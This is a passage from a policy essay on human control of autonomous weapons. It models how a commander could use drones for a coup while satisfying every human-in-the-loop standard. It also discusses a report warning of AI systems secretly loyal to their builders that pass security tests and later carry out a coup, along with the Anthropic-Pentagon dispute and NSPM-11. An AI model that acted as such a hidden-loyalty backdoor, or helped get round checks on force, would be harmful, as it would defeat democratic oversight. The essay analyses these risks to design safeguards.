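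An expiry or renewal requirement would apply even when everything was going well, whereas the US Department of Defense directive's rule applies only when a weapon cannot finish an engagement within its limits. The larger difference is who sets the limits. Under the directive, they follow "commander and operator intentions", so a commander who intended to patrol the whole country for three months could set limits to match. An expiry rule restrains that commander only if somebody else sets the maximum and the commander can't change it.

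### The same drones outside parliament

Now suppose the commander wants to seize power and sends the same forty drones against the guards of the country's own parliament. The guards' armed vehicles are stationed around the building, so the drones can attack them without new software.

The commander meets the definition of a human in the loop by sitting at the console and personally approving every target. To be a human on the loop, the commander can simply watch the attack, even if they veto nothing. The definition of a human out of the loop requires only that the commander activate the drone.

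A commander who knows the weapon and the victims also satisfies meaningful human control, and may satisfy it better than during the patrol. Suppose the attack covers a quarter of a square kilometer and lasts an hour, and traffic is a hundred times as dense in the capital as in the countryside. The expected number of unseen civilian vehicles is then 10 × 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, compared with 2,880 for the patrol.

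Article 36's element of accountability requires commanders to answer for their attacks, but it might not help here, because a commander who succeeds may appoint the prosecutors. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not clearly apply either, because the drones search for vehicles.

The commander has exercised human judgment in the American sense too. By choosing this particular group of vehicles, the commander may have made the attack semi-autonomous, a category that requires fewer approvals.

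The attack is still murder, and probably treason. The law forbids it but does not put anyone in a position to stop it. The standards for the human role might have done that, but the commander alone satisfies each of them, because none requires a second, independent person.

### Which human decides

The commander might not want to do everything alone, and would then need operators. Soldiers have sometimes stopped a coup at this stage. In August 1991, hard-liners trying to take power in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but officers in the elite units they relied on refused or stalled, and the assault did not take place.

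Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the state. If leaders could replace these soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, they could seize power without persuading many people to help. Davidson and colleagues think a very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup in an established democracy.

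Their report mainly concerns AI more capable than humans across a broad range of tasks, and forty drones are much more limited. The drones still need mechanics, people to load the weapons and a working communications network. The commander would also have to govern the country the next morning. But the mechanics may have finished their work before anyone mentions parliament, and an attack that lasts an hour gives them little time to react.

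Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard either, since many coups have succeeded because soldiers obeyed. Whether refusals can stop an attack depends on how many willing people the commander needs. Suppose a commander has 1,000 troops and one in ten would take part. Those 100 are too few for an assault that needs 300 soldiers, but more than enough for a drone attack that needs three operators, even if the other 900 refuse.

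The commander still has to know which hundred operators are willing. If the drones required approval from three operators, and someone else assigned them at random, the chance that all three were willing would be about one in a thousand. A commander who could choose operators for their loyalty could pick three who were likely to approve. Rules about who assigns operators could therefore matter as much as rules about what operators do.

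This would become more important if one organization controlled most of a country's autonomous weapons. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the new US command would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Putting the operators and their training in one place would make it easier for a future leader to choose operators for political loyalty, though nothing published about the command suggests that the Pentagon would do so.

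Operators have a legal duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, troops must obey lawful orders and may generally infer that an order is lawful. That inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying an order is also no defense if the soldier knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

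An operator seems clearly to have a duty to refuse an order to attack parliament, provided they know that is the order. But the commander could say that terrorists have killed the real guards and taken their vehicles, and an operator looking at a vehicle from above would have no easy way to check. The duty's usefulness also depends on how many people are in a position to refuse at the right moment. With a human out of the loop, only the people who activate the drones can refuse, and they might have been ordered only to "patrol the center of the capital".

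The directive applies to the Pentagon, including the military services and combatant commands, but not to the CIA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. A police or intelligence agency that bought the forty drones would not need to follow the directive's rules on human judgment. The directive requires approval for foreign sales of these weapons under existing procedures, but it does not bind the foreign army that receives them.

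### Adding a second person

A second person would make a difference only if the commander could not choose, replace, promote or punish that person. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons would be a start, but if both people are in the same unit, the same commander may control both their careers.

The second person's approval could practically be required at the fixed boundary. Suppose the drones cannot attack outside their 400 square kilometers, and moving the boundary requires one code from the commander and another from an officer in a different command. The patrol could then proceed without extra approvals or delay, but to send the drones to parliament, the commander would have to persuade an officer who had no part in the plot.

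The arrangement has drawbacks. If the enemy broke through in the next valley at three in the morning, the drones would have to wait for the second officer to answer. The commander might also threaten that officer or find a technician who could remove the lock. And if the head of government were behind the plot, both officers would be under the plotter's command. Someone outside the executive, such as a court or a legislative committee, would then have to hold the second code, and few armed forces would accept that for ordinary operations.

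Another candidate is the company that supplies the drones or their AI. Its staff don't serve under the commander, who can't court-martial them.

The simplest way for a supplier to refuse is not to sell the technology for certain uses, but this stops the commander only if no other capable company will sell it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would reduce the danger from any one provider, but also make a single company's refusal easier to get around.

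The supplier could instead train the AI to refuse some orders, such as an attack near parliament. That might work even if every operator were loyal to the commander. But the AI would have to recognize the situation from information that the commander may control, and it might also refuse when terrorists really had taken the building. Someone with enough access and skill could also retrain it.

A remote off switch would give the supplier only a veto. To use it, the supplier would have to learn of the attack within the hour and still have a link to the drones, and on a classified military network it might see nothing. The supplier would be a real checkpoint only if it had to issue a code before each mission. An executive with that power could paralyze an army during a war, out of principle, under foreign pressure or for money.

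The supplier could be a greater danger to parliament than the commander if it had a hidden way into the forty drones. Davidson and colleagues also warn that leaders of AI projects could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon had asked in January for unrestricted use of the company's technology for "all lawful purposes".

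The company's chief executive explained why on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but argued that the best current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

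He objected to domestic surveillance on grounds of power as well as reliability. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. So a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would still allow some of what worried the company.

The government's main argument was that military authority and operational control belong to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, put it in written comments reported by Fox News. The public can vote out a president but not the head of a company.

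Hegseth also made the practical argument that AI models with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the President's policies, raised a similar concern (Thayer, 2026). It argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses.

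The two sides were closer on some points than their public quarrel suggested. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. If the Pentagon dropped the company, Anthropic would help it move to another provider without disrupting missions. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the immediate dispute was more about whether a supplier could prohibit those uses in a contract than about a planned weapon.

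The government did more than end the contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security on February 27 and March 3. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The formal letter was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

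Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products and called the measure "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

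On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the Pentagon's decision reasonable given Anthropic's refusal. It accepted Hegseth's concern about models shutting down and rejected the retaliation claim.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the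 court does not appear to have announced a decision, so the designation it upheld still stands.

Neither outcome would give the company control over how the military uses AI. Even under Judge Lin's ruling, the Pentagon may stop using Claude and choose another provider, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. The courts are deciding what the government may do to a company that refuses. Their decision still affects whether suppliers can serve as a check, because fewer will refuse if they could lose much more than the contract.

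Anthropic's refusal also came very early. It concerned what the company would provide, and the company did not ask to approve missions or strikes. If the AI in the forty drones came from a company with the same policy, the commander would have broken that policy by using it to select targets without a human. But a rule against fully autonomous weapons only requires a human in the loop, so it would have allowed the attack on parliament with a loyal operator approving each target, unless another contract term forbade it.

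### No off switch for suppliers

The President's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, turned the government's position into a general rule. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They can enforce these requirements through contract clauses "or other means".

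The rule makes military sense. A pilot should not have to wonder whether a company in California will switch off the targeting software over a payment dispute. An enemy could also try to find and use any remote switch. Even a strong opponent of autonomous weapons could agree that soldiers under fire need equipment that works.

But the rule depends on who can stop the system, not on what the system is doing. A supplier must be unable to stop an attack, whether the target is an invading army or parliament. The remote off switch would clearly break the rule, and so would a code that the company issued before each mission.

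It is less clear whether the rule covers an AI trained to refuse certain orders. The refusal could be considered a feature of the product, since the company may be unable to interfere after delivering the model, and the government could know about the training and approve it. An official could reply that the company has prevented some uses in advance, which has the same effect as a switch. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape their internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives. A model that would refuse to help attack parliament, whatever its instructions, might fail that requirement too.

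Companies can still decline to sell to the government, but those that sell with conditions risk losing their contracts. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. This includes work they do as subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations says this requires agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, and notes that many see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

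Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, and that the memorandum allows a waiver for it. The government's dealings with suppliers are therefore subject to expiry and renewal, but the memorandum requires neither for a mission.

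The supplier rule also covers more agencies than the directive on autonomous weapons. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or serves a national security role. An intelligence agency with armed drones would have to ensure that its supplier could not stop the drones, but the directive's requirement of human judgment would not apply to it. The memorandum orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which could close part of this gap.

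The memorandum does require agencies to use AI consistently with the Constitution and civil liberties, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for this. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a response from the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to these rights. Accountability would probably deter some commanders, but it would be less of a deterrent to one who expected to seize power that day.

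The rule bars companies and adversaries from holding the power to stop a system, but not other parts of the government. An inspector general, a judge or an officer in another command could hold the second code for the drones' boundary. The updated directive must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", which the Pentagon might read as ruling out anyone outside that chain. But the memorandum defines the chain of command as existing to accomplish "a lawful objective", so Congress could argue that a second code blocks no legitimate order when it keeps a commander from sending drones to parliament.
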